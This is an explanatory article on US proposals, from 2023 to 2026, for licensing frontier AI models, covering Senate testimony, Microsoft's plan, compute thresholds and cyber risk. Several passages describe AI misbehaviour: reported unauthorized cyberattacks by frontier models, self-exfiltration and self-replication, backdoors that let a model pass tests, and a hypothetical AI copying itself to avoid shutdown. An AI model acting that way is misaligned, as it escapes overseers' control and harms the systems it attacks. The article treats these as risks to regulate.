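# Proposals for a US Federal Licensing Agency for Frontier AI Models

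## What is a license for an AI model?

A license for an AI model is government permission that a developer must obtain before steps such as training the model or releasing it to the public. The government can refuse the license, attach conditions to it, or revoke it. Federal agencies already license nuclear reactors and vaccines. No federal law requires a license for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

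Four proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have changed that for the most capable models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for licensing at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, and on May 25 Microsoft proposed licenses for large models and the data centers that host them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses both proposals. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a plan for an independent licensing body on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024, in the policy archive AGORA), which would require a license before a model's release. Both Senate proposals are frameworks, which state principles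 for a future law but have no statutory wording or legal force.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not required a license to build or release an AI model. Several AI bills and drafts were circulating in the Capitol, with no clear consensus on what might become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). One pending bill, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes it as still in committee. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that existing powers, including export licenses, might achieve some of the same goals, but that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need a new statute.

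### How a license differs from other rules

Lawmakers have proposed several other duties for AI developers that are easy to mistake for licensing. Asking who has to act first and who bears the burden of proof helps distinguish them from licensing.

Under a licensing law, the developer first applies to the agency and generally has to prove that it qualifies. This is the usual rule for US licenses, according to USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*. Guha and colleagues describe how the process works for vaccines. The manufacturer sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, a draft label, and extensive information about the vaccine and itself. It then waits while the agency reviews the application and, in some cases, inspects the manufacturer.

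| Rule | Who acts first | Who has to prove what | If the government does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License | The developer applies | The developer shows that it meets the test | The developer has to wait |
| Registration | The developer tells an authority that it or its model exists | The developer proves nothing; an authority that wants to stop the model needs another power and its own evidence | The developer goes ahead |
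| Notification | The developer reports an event, such as the start of training or an accident | As with registration | The developer goes ahead |
| Audit | An auditor examines the model or the developer's records | The developer gives access; the auditor has to find the faults | The developer goes ahead, unless a law ties release to the result |
| Liability | An injured person sues after the harm | The person suing shows that the law makes the developer responsible | The developer goes ahead and may have to pay later |

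The main argument for a license is that it can prevent a dangerous act, whereas ordinary enforcement penalizes a developer after it has broken a rule, as Anderljung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They would require licenses only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing might well be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

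Some measures now before Congress resemble licensing because they would let the government stop a model. Unlike licensing, they put the burden of proof on the government, so a developer could proceed until the government had made its case. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower draft bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

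A requirement can be a license even if it goes by another name. The practical test is whether a developer has to wait for approval. The federal definition of a license, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, includes permits, certificates, charters, registrations and any "other form of permission." Pesticide makers in the US need what the law calls a registration, but Guha and colleagues class it with requirements that work as licenses because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before approving one. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a "charter" for AI companies in October 2026. A company would need the charter to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so it is also a license.

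A single law can also combine these tools. Romney and his colleagues wanted developers to notify the government before training a model and to get a license before releasing it.

### What a licensing statute has to contain

For an agency to license AI models, the statute has to specify which models are covered, which activities require a license, what test applicants must meet, who decides on applications, and how violations are penalized.

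Congress could require licenses for certain AI models, based on their size, abilities or intended use, or for certain companies. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would license companies. According to Guha and colleagues, it would apply to "dominant" online platforms, including generative AI companies, and would measure dominance by monthly users and annual sales. A company license would cover whatever the company goes on to build, much as a lawyer's license covers each new case. If the license applied to the model instead, the developer would need a new one for each model.

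The gated act is the step that a developer needs permission to take, such as training the model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. Most proposals gate release, as drug regulation does. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a gate at release may come too late. Thieves can take a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and test them on small groups well before launch, and some models may never go on sale because the developer would rather sell what the models produce. Earlier gates have precedents, such as the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before anyone may test it.

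A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter the model. The second practice is called open weights. The difference matters to a licensing agency because a developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but revoking a license would not remove published weights from other people's computers. A developer can lose control of the weights quickly even when it means to share them narrowly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted them on multiple websites.

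The test sets out what the applicant has to show. It would normally include a pre-deployment evaluation, in which testers measure the model's capabilities and try to defeat its safeguards before users get access. A passing standard is harder to set for an AI model than for a car. Crash tests imitate common accidents, as Guha and colleagues note, but the makers of a general-purpose model may not know its full range of uses when they finish it. Developers also update their models frequently, and an update can change how a model behaves, so the statute or the agency has to settle how large a change requires a new application. The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI, and has begun to explore plans under which one approval also covers certain later updates. The test can also cover the developer's practices. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal, as quoted in *Certified Safe*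 (2024), would condition licenses on programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting.

The body that decides whether to grant a license needs staff who can judge the evidence. Congress could create a new agency, extend an existing department's powers or set up a committee of several departments. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, shows that the government can build this expertise. However, frontier models are not limited to one use in one industry, as those devices are. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) estimates that establishing an agency, eligibility criteria and evaluation standards would take months, if not years.

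Without sanctions, a developer could skip the application. The usual sanctions are fines and the loss of the license. Anderljung and colleagues would consider shutting a company out of the market in extreme cases, such as when it defies a regulator's instructions and keeps releasing models that help criminals do billions of dollars' worth of damage. The Sanders–Casar bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

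### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that group keeps changing, a statute needs a criterion that a developer can check. A rule that applies before training can't rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, because the model doesn't exist yet. The most common choice is a compute threshold, a legal line set at a certain number of arithmetic operations in training.

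Developers can estimate the number in advance. During training the model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a program adjusts the model's parameters (mostly the weights described above) to improve its predictions. Each token costs about six operations per parameter. Roughly two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and the other four into working out how to correct it. So:

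training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and only that part counts.) Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

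*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data center chip, could complete a training run of 10^22 operations in about a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 16,000 of the chips ten weeks. Few companies can afford this, which is a large part of the threshold's appeal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a rule would affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each, and leave smaller developers alone.

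President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10^25, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Romney's group adopted the 10^26 threshold from the executive order, and the FRONTIER Act uses it too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

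A training-compute threshold can go out of date, mainly because developers learn to get more out of each operation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that *An International Agreement* counts as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a thirtieth of a 10^26 threshold. Developers can also shift computation from training to use, where the threshold doesn't count it, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* argues that a model that does more work per answer may need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass.

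The threshold can also end up covering too many models. According to *An International Agreement*, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, so a threshold at that level would no longer single out the frontier. The obvious remedy is to let someone change the threshold without new legislation. The EU gives that power to the European Commission, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, and Romney's group wanted regular re-evaluation. This helps only if the agency notices in time that the threshold no longer reflects the danger.

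### Three kinds of cyber risk

People use "cybersecurity" throughout the debate over licensing to refer to at least three different dangers. A license condition that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

Cyber misuse is the use of a model to attack computer systems, for example by having it find a flaw in a company's software and write code to exploit it. As a license condition, an agency could require an evaluation of the model's hacking skills and safeguards that fit the result, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or vetting customers before they get its full abilities. The agency could also refuse permission to publish the weights, since anyone who has them can remove these safeguards.

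In model theft, the AI company is the victim, and the thief copies the weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is no protection, because the thief can retrain it to drop those refusals. A license condition against theft therefore has to cover the developer's own security, including who can reach the weights and how the company would detect a copy leaving its network. It also has to apply from training onward, since the weights are worth stealing before the model is released. In the text that AGORA reproduces, Romney's group lists safeguards against cyber threats and security standards against leaks and theft as separate duties.

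Autonomous intrusion occurs when a model enters systems without authorization and without a person telling it to. This was not yet a familiar problem when the proposals of 2023 and 2024 were written, but by December 2026 AP was reporting that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks." Vetting customers does not prevent an attack that no customer requested, and securing the weights does not stop a model that is running on the developer's own machines with an outside connection. The license conditions that would help are containment measures, such as isolating the model from other networks, monitoring its activity, and being able to shut it down. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists isolation among the accident-prevention features that a licensing regime would need, and Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would legally require the ability to shut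 a system down. Developers would need these measures during training and internal testing, when a model may already have the tools to break into other systems but a license that gates only release would not yet apply.

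## What did witnesses ask the Senate for in 2023?

Altman made his request on May 16 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The other witnesses that day were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. On July 25 the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All six wanted new rules for AI, but they disagreed on whether a developer should need permission to release a model and who should give it.

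### What Altman asked for

Altman (2023) was cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, saying that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability threshold. Because he wrote "or", the government could have followed this advice by requiring registration alone.

Altman went much further in person, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman replied that OpenAI had "been calling for this." He said he would be enthusiastic about a new agency and agreed that it should be able to take a license away. Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three rules they would adopt if they were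 "queen or king for a day." Altman named a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits.

| | Written testimony | Answer to Kennedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rule | The government should consider licensing or registration | A new agency licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" |
| Testing | Developers test their models before release, have outsiders test them, and publish the results | A model has to pass specific tests before deployment |
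| Outside check | Experts and organizations help to develop methods of external validation | Independent experts audit each model against the standards |
| Enforcement | "Incentives for full compliance" | The agency can take the license away |

Altman seems to have personally favored a licensing agency in May 2023, though he later changed his position. He gave the stronger version on the spot in answer to a hypothetical question, so it was not a worked-out plan from OpenAI, but he had already told Graham much the same, so it was not a slip. His prepared statement committed OpenAI to much less.

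The scheme was also meant for future models. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing system for a technology with so many uses, Altman answered that the models available then didn't need one. He wanted licensing as AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and said this might take a long time. By that standard, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would probably not have needed a license.

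Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models should require a license. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but the government would have to change it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. As examples, he suggested the ability to change people's beliefs or behavior, or to help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for less capable models to avoid holding back startups, academic researchers and open-source developers. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead.

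Altman did not make clear whether developers would need a license to train a model or only to release it. His written testimony covers both development and release. He told Kennedy that the tests would come before deployment, but when Hawley asked about a six-month pause in AI development, he said that what mattered was safety standards that a model has to pass before training. The agency could not have run his preferred capability tests on an untrained model, so it would have had to rely on compute or on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

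### What an applicant would have had to show

Under Altman's proposal, an applicant would first test its model and have outside experts test it too. When Blumenthal asked him about "nutrition labels" for AI, Altman said the applicant would then publish the results, including the model's weaknesses.

Altman also proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can self-replicate (set up working copies of itself on other machines) and self-exfiltrate (copy its own weights out of the developer's systems). A model that failed such a test could not be deployed. Finally, experts from outside both the company and the agency would confirm that the model met the safety thresholds, including percentage scores on particular questions.

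OpenAI had already done some of this voluntarily. According to Altman, it spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, with outside experts trying to provoke harmful behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to act autonomously. Marcus objected that OpenAI had endorsed independent pre-release audits but, as far as he knew, had not submitted to any.

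Altman told Senator Christopher Coons that during those six months OpenAI had also been deciding what the standards for release would be. In effect, the company set the standards, tested its own model against them and judged the results. Under the licensing proposal in his answer to Kennedy, the agency and the auditors would have taken over at least the judging. His written testimony proposed that a broad range of experts and organizations help write and update the standards.

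Altman did not specify a passing score for any test, a deadline for the agency's decision, or a rule for models that change after approval. He offered to send Kennedy and Ossoff more detail.

Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a model from having a dangerous ability or only forbid the harmful act. Altman said both, which would have made the scheme quite strict. A limit on ability could keep a model off the market even if its developer had trained it to refuse every harmful request. Such a limit is easier to defend for abilities with few good uses than for those that defenders also need, which are common in computer security. A model that can find flaws in software, for example, can help the owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them.

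### Where cyber risk came in

Most of the cybersecurity section in Altman's written testimony describes how OpenAI protected itself, mainly against model theft. The company hired outsiders to try to break into its systems, guarded against dishonest insiders, and paid researchers who reported security flaws. It kept the weights of its most powerful models within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and customers could use those models only by sending requests over the internet.

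Altman discusses cyber misuse in one short paragraph at the end of that section. He acknowledges that AI tools can help people carry out cyberattacks as well as defend against them. He mentions a planned grant program for defensive research, an internal working group, and security researchers who tested GPT-4 before its release. Elsewhere he notes that OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from generating malware.

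He does not connect any of this to licensing. The passage on licensing comes several headings later and does not mention cyberattacks. He also did not name hacking when Ossoff asked him which capabilities should trigger a license, although he ended his two examples with "things like that."

The closest he came to proposing a test for cyber misuse was a test for self-exfiltration. A model would probably have to get past its developer's security to copy its own weights out, so the test would measure some hacking skill. But it would be a poor substitute for an evaluation of cyber misuse, because a model that couldn't escape from a well-defended AI company might still be a great help to someone attacking a hospital that runs old software.

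The senators didn't press him on the subject. Near the end of the hearing, Hawley listed the harms as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections. Blumenthal said the threats from foreign adversaries were "very real and urgent," but that the subcommittee would not deal with them that day.

Marcus was the only May witness to give cyber risk as a reason for review before release. His example was AutoGPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's technology and could write code and act on the internet with little supervision. He told Hirono that before a company released such a product, an outside agency should make sure that it would not cause cybersecurity problems, or that there were ways to deal with them. He worried more about where the technology was going than about what it could already do. In the appendix to his testimony, he described ChaosGPT, a related experiment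 in which a program was told to destroy humanity, as ineffective and not to be taken seriously in its current form.

AutoGPT would have been hard to regulate under the licensing scheme Altman had in mind. Other people built it on top of OpenAI's models, so it was not itself a new model, and a license for GPT-4 would not automatically have covered it. To cover it, Congress would have had to license products as well as models, or make OpenAI responsible for what its customers built.

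### Marcus's model: the FDA

Marcus wanted a new cabinet-level organization. He argued that there were many risks, the field moved fast, and somebody had to gather technical expertise and coordinate existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, that could each deal with part of the problem.

Marcus told Senator Kennedy that he would start with a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release. The developer would have to make a "safety case," an argument with evidence that its product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified scientists from outside the company would judge it. This test is broader than Altman's. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still fail Marcus's review if, for example, it gave people bad medical advice and its benefits didn't outweigh that harm.

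Marcus also differed on the trigger, which for him was mainly the number of users. He came back several times to products that reach 100 million people without external review. He thought a developer could first release a product to 1 million or even 10 million people and find the problems at that scale. A trigger based on user numbers suits harms that grow with the audience, such as misinformation, better than it suits cyber misuse, where a small group with access to a capable model could do serious damage.

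Marcus also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" that could track products after release and recall them, and more money for research on AI safety.

Senator Dick Durbin asked how a US agency could deal with AI from abroad. Marcus favored an international agency and had argued for one in *The Economist* the month before. Altman said the US should act first but that the rules would eventually have to be global. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. He thought US influence over AI companies and the supply of chips might persuade other countries to join. OpenAI also proposed an international agency in a post that May.

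### Montgomery's case for regulating uses

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation." In the written statement that Digital Watch reproduces, she compares AI to a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or an airplane. The safety rules for desks and airplanes differ, and they don't depend on the wrench. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI, such as credit decisions and police investigations. Companies would have to assess the impact of AI in those uses, test it for bias, and tell people when they were dealing with a machine.

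She also didn't want to delay action on present harms by waiting for a new agency, since regulators already had authority over many of the areas that worried the senators. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

Montgomery's position was less firm under questioning. Graham asked whether Congress should create an agency, and she said, "I don't think so." When he asked whether these tools should need a license, she answered that some of them potentially should. Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." IBM therefore did not oppose all licensing, but Montgomery never described a license she would support.

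Hirono identified a weakness in regulating AI by use. The same model can write a harmless joke or help someone commit election fraud, so its developer can't assign it to one risk category. Rules for declared uses also don't address cyber misuse. A bank can file an impact assessment for the AI it uses to decide on loans, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the bank won't file one. To prevent this, someone has to restrict the model or access to it, and those rules don't require the developer to do so.

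### How the senators reacted

Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Support for licensing crossed party lines. Graham, a Republican, endorsed it most clearly and thought the threat of losing a license would give companies a strong reason to behave well. Welch, a Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with the technology and that the country "absolutely" had to have an agency. He had introduced a bill for a digital commission in the previous Congress and planned to do so again with Senator Michael Bennet. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, and thought AI would change life as much as cars had.

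Hawley was the main skeptic, though he and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body four months later. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch. He suggested that Congress instead create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, so that the threat of huge damages would keep developers careful. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, since they can take a decade or more, and he doubted that current law covered harms such as mass misinformation. He did not want to rule out lawsuits, however, and Altman said that clearer laws on the subject would be good.

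Kennedy first asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway. When Marcus suggested FDA-style review, Kennedy said he was not sure he agreed.

Blumenthal was open to an agency but worried about its capacity. He drew on his 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general to warn the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around 'em" if they lacked money and scientific expertise. This concern applies especially to the tests Altman proposed, because an agency that can't run them, or can't tell when a developer has run them badly, would have to take the applicant's word for the results.

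### The hearing of July 25

The second hearing took place four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wanted Congress to go further by requiring new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, oversee the testing.

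Amodei did not use the word "license" or specify who would confirm that a model had passed. His plan would be a license if NIST or another public body had to confirm it, and a mandatory audit if the developer or an auditor could. Either way, a model that failed could not go on sale, so his request was stronger than Altman's written one. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome."

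Cyber risk has a much larger place in his plan. Testing would give top priority to national security risks, including the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials. AI companies would also have to meet strict security standards to keep their models from being stolen, and testers could measure whether autonomous systems could escape human control. His plan therefore addresses all three kinds of cyber risk, at least in outline. Some tests would take place at regular checkpoints during training, so that testers could find a dangerous ability before the developer finished the model.

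The evidence Amodei offered was about biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could help with the hardest steps of a biological attack, and found that models could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that models might fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers took precautions. His only claim about cyberattacks was that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible.

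He also acknowledged that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that it was hard to learn what bad behavior a model was capable of without releasing it widely. This weakens any system that relies on tests to approve models before release, because the agency would have to decide without some of the most important evidence. He proposed funding research on measurement alongside the tests.

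Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, gives another reason to doubt the tests. He describes research showing that a company hired to train a model can hide an undetectable backdoor in it. The model behaves normally until somebody supplies a specially designed input, and then produces whatever output the attacker wants. A model with such a backdoor could therefore pass a licensing test. The other witnesses mostly worried about attacks that use AI systems, rather than attacks on them.

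The measures Russell proposes in his summary include basic safety requirements and removing systems that violate them from the market. By itself, such a rule is closer to a product recall than to a license. He also told the senators that there was "no doubt" the country would need an agency, according to MeriTalk's *AI Experts Call for a Single AI Regulatory Agency*. He expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output and thought it needed its own regulator.

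Bengio (2023) made the most far-reaching request for licensing at either hearing. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* proposes licenses for "companies and people with access to highly capable systems" and compares them to the rules that decide who may fly a passenger jet or hold a security clearance. Altman wanted to license the development and release of models, whereas Bengio wanted to license the people and organizations that handle them. Only license holders could have the source code of a model above a critical level of competence, or the trained model itself, so nobody could publish its weights for everyone to download.

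Bengio proposed registration, separately from licensing, for models trained with more than a specified amount of compute. Developers would also document their safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterward, so that independent auditors could check it. He wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and thought AI needed closer scrutiny than drugs, transportation or nuclear power. To keep a few licensed corporations from gaining too much power, he wanted to require a substantial fraction of license holders to spread the benefits of AI, for example in return for public funding.

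Bengio noted that people without expertise had already coaxed GPT-4 into finding security vulnerabilities, and warned that future systems could design computer viruses that defeat current defenses. He also described a hypothetical AI system with superhuman hacking skills, internet access and a bank account, which might break into other computers and copy itself to many places so that nobody could shut it down. He said scientists could not rule this out, but did not claim that any existing model could do it. His proposals included limits on what highly capable systems can do on the internet. Because computer viruses cross borders, he also called for a treaty and a United Nations agency like the IAEA, which would set common standards for access to AI and for defenses against cyberattacks.

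## What did Microsoft propose?

Microsoft published its plan for regulating AI on May 25, 2023, nine days after Altman testified. The company called for two kinds of license, one for developers of the most capable models and one for operators of the data centers that train and run them. In *Governing AI*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, endorsed Altman's call for licensing and wanted a new federal agency to run the system (Smith, 2023). At the launch in Washington, he said the agency would learn about a model's testing before its release and that "AI will require a license," GeekWire reported.

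Smith called these early ideas that needed more work. He divided the responsibilities in more detail than Altman had, but he did not propose a passing score for any test, a deadline for the agency, or a penalty for developers who did not apply.

### Which layers would need a license

Smith wanted the law to follow the "technology stack," the layers of hardware and software behind an AI product. He focused on three layers: data centers, models, and applications. OpenAI developed GPT-4, for example, on a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. The finished model ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in data centers in several countries. Applications such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat passed users' requests to the model and returned its answers.

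Models and data centers would need licenses, but Smith thought existing law could handle most applications without a new set of rules. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender in mortgage decisions, for example, even if an AI system makes them. Regulators would need more AI experts to enforce such laws.

In September 2023, Senator Ossoff asked Smith whether Microsoft would need a license to use a GPT model in its Office programs, or whether the model would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He compared the model to a new Boeing airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before United Airlines can fly it. A program like AutoGPT would therefore probably not have needed its own license.

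### Which models would count

Smith called the small number of models at or near the frontier "highly capable". Developers train them on data from across the internet, and they can do many new tasks without further training. His use of GPT-4 as an example suggests that some existing models might have needed a license, though Altman had told the Senate that they didn't.

This description is too vague for a statute, and Smith left the government to set the exact threshold, with advice from Microsoft and other developers. He suggested starting with a compute threshold, without giving a number, and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities. His reasons were much the same as Altman's.

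Smith gave Ossoff an example of a model that a compute threshold could miss. A university researcher might publish a small model that does only four things well, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4. If one of the four is helping to create a dangerous virus, the model needs controls too. A capability threshold could cover it, but only if somebody tested the model and found the ability. Smith called this one of the hard questions in designing a license and did not claim to have solved it.

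### What each licensee would have had to do

Smith proposed different duties for the two kinds of licensee, though he described some of them only as possibilities.

| | Model developer | Data-center operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To qualify | Assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities; have internal and external experts test it extensively before release | Meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and possibly comply with export controls |
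| During training | Notify the regulator before large training runs and pass several checkpoints | Possibly report computing use that looks like a large training run |
| At release | Use a licensed data center and limit access according to the remaining risk | Help to confirm that the developer has the right licenses |
| After release | Monitor whether safeguards work and the model stays under human control | Protect the model from attack, share information about threats, and identify customers in some sensitive cases |

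Smith wrote of a license to "develop or deploy" a model, which could mean that developers needed permission before training. When Ossoff asked him directly, he said it should mostly be a license to deploy. Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. The proposal most likely meant that a developer would have needed a licensed data center for training, but could have started without the agency's approval of the model itself.

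Smith took the customer checks from banking. Banks must verify who their customers are, judge the risk each one poses, and watch for suspicious transactions, to make money laundering harder. He extended this "know your customer" rule to AI under the name KY3C, for customer, cloud and content. The company dealing directly with a customer would check that customer's identity, at least for sensitive uses. This company could be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud provider. "Know your cloud" would require developers to use licensed data centers. "Know your content" would require labels on AI-generated video and audio, which have little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

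Licensing data centers was mainly a way to enforce the license for models. A developer could start a large training run without telling the regulator, but it would struggle to hide thousands of chips running for weeks from the company that owned them. That company could alert the regulator, which could then check whether the developer had given notice.

This would work best if developers had to use large data centers that the US could regulate. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators at the September hearing that no country or company controlled such a chokepoint. He said developers could train models anywhere in the world, and even a very large model's parameters would fit on a USB drive. Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune*, pointed to a startup called Together that had proposed training large models on unused computers, including people's laptops. This was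 a weaker objection than Dally's because it was only a proposal. Smith noted that running a finished model takes less specialized equipment than training one, which means a stolen model could run where nobody could have built it.

Open weights were a more immediate problem. Anyone can download an open model and run it outside a licensed data center, so its developer can't know all its users. Kahn concluded that open-source developers probably couldn't meet the customer checks. Smith told Ossoff that Microsoft was building safety controls into its data centers so that customers could run open models there but not use them for serious harm. Those controls wouldn't affect users who ran the models elsewhere.

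### AI that controls power, water or traffic

Smith separately proposed requiring "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and city traffic. He compared these to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854, which stopped the elevator's fall after Otis cut its cable.

The government would first decide which systems needed safety brakes. Smith suggested starting with those that affect large networks, direct physical equipment, act at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that answers questions from a power company's customers would not qualify. Developers would have to build in a way to detect unintended behavior and switch the system off, and operators would have to test these brakes regularly.

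These systems could run only in licensed data centers, where the data-center operator would have a second means of stopping them. If an AI system that balanced a city's power supply malfunctioned, the power company would use the brake in its own software. If that failed, the data-center operator could stop the system separately. People or simpler equipment would have to be ready to take over, because shutting off the system could itself cause a blackout.

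Smith anticipated the objection that a more capable AI system might learn to get around its brakes. He replied that the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that they weren't capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The tests covered only the models of 2023, and Smith agreed that testing had to continue as models improved.

### Which cyber risks the plan covered

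Smith's plan was strongest against model theft. He called the weights the "crown jewels" of highly capable models and warned that people could easily move them across borders. His data-center license would have required cybersecurity and physical security. Because it covered both training and deployment, it could have protected a model before release. In its voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) listed support for licensing among its cybersecurity measures. It also promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit to make theft harder.

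The plan was much vaguer about cyber misuse. Smith warned that some people would use AI as a weapon and wanted developers to look for dangerous capabilities, but he did not name hacking as one of them. His requirements were broad enough for an agency to have added a hacking test. The customer checks would also have helped against criminals who used a hosted model. In his written Senate testimony in September, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) gave theft and fraud as examples of what those checks should prevent.

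Smith discussed infrastructure failure at length, but mostly failures caused by AI systems that controlled the infrastructure. A safety brake would help if such a system malfunctioned or an attacker corrupted it, but not if hackers used AI to attack a power company that ran its grid with ordinary software.

The same limit applies to autonomous intrusion. A model that writes software does not control critical infrastructure, so the plan would not have required a safety brake for it, even if it could break into another company's servers. The closest protection in the plan was monitoring to make sure that models remained under human control, but Smith proposed this for models already released. Testing at the training checkpoints might have found the danger earlier, if the agency had required the right tests.

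### Smith's Senate testimony

Smith appeared before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on September 12, four days after they announced their plan. In his written testimony, he called the plan "a strong and positive step" and supported its central idea, a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. He also welcomed its proposals for testing before release, safety brakes and separate duties for companies that develop AI and companies that use it. He said many important details were unresolved, including the effect on open-source models.

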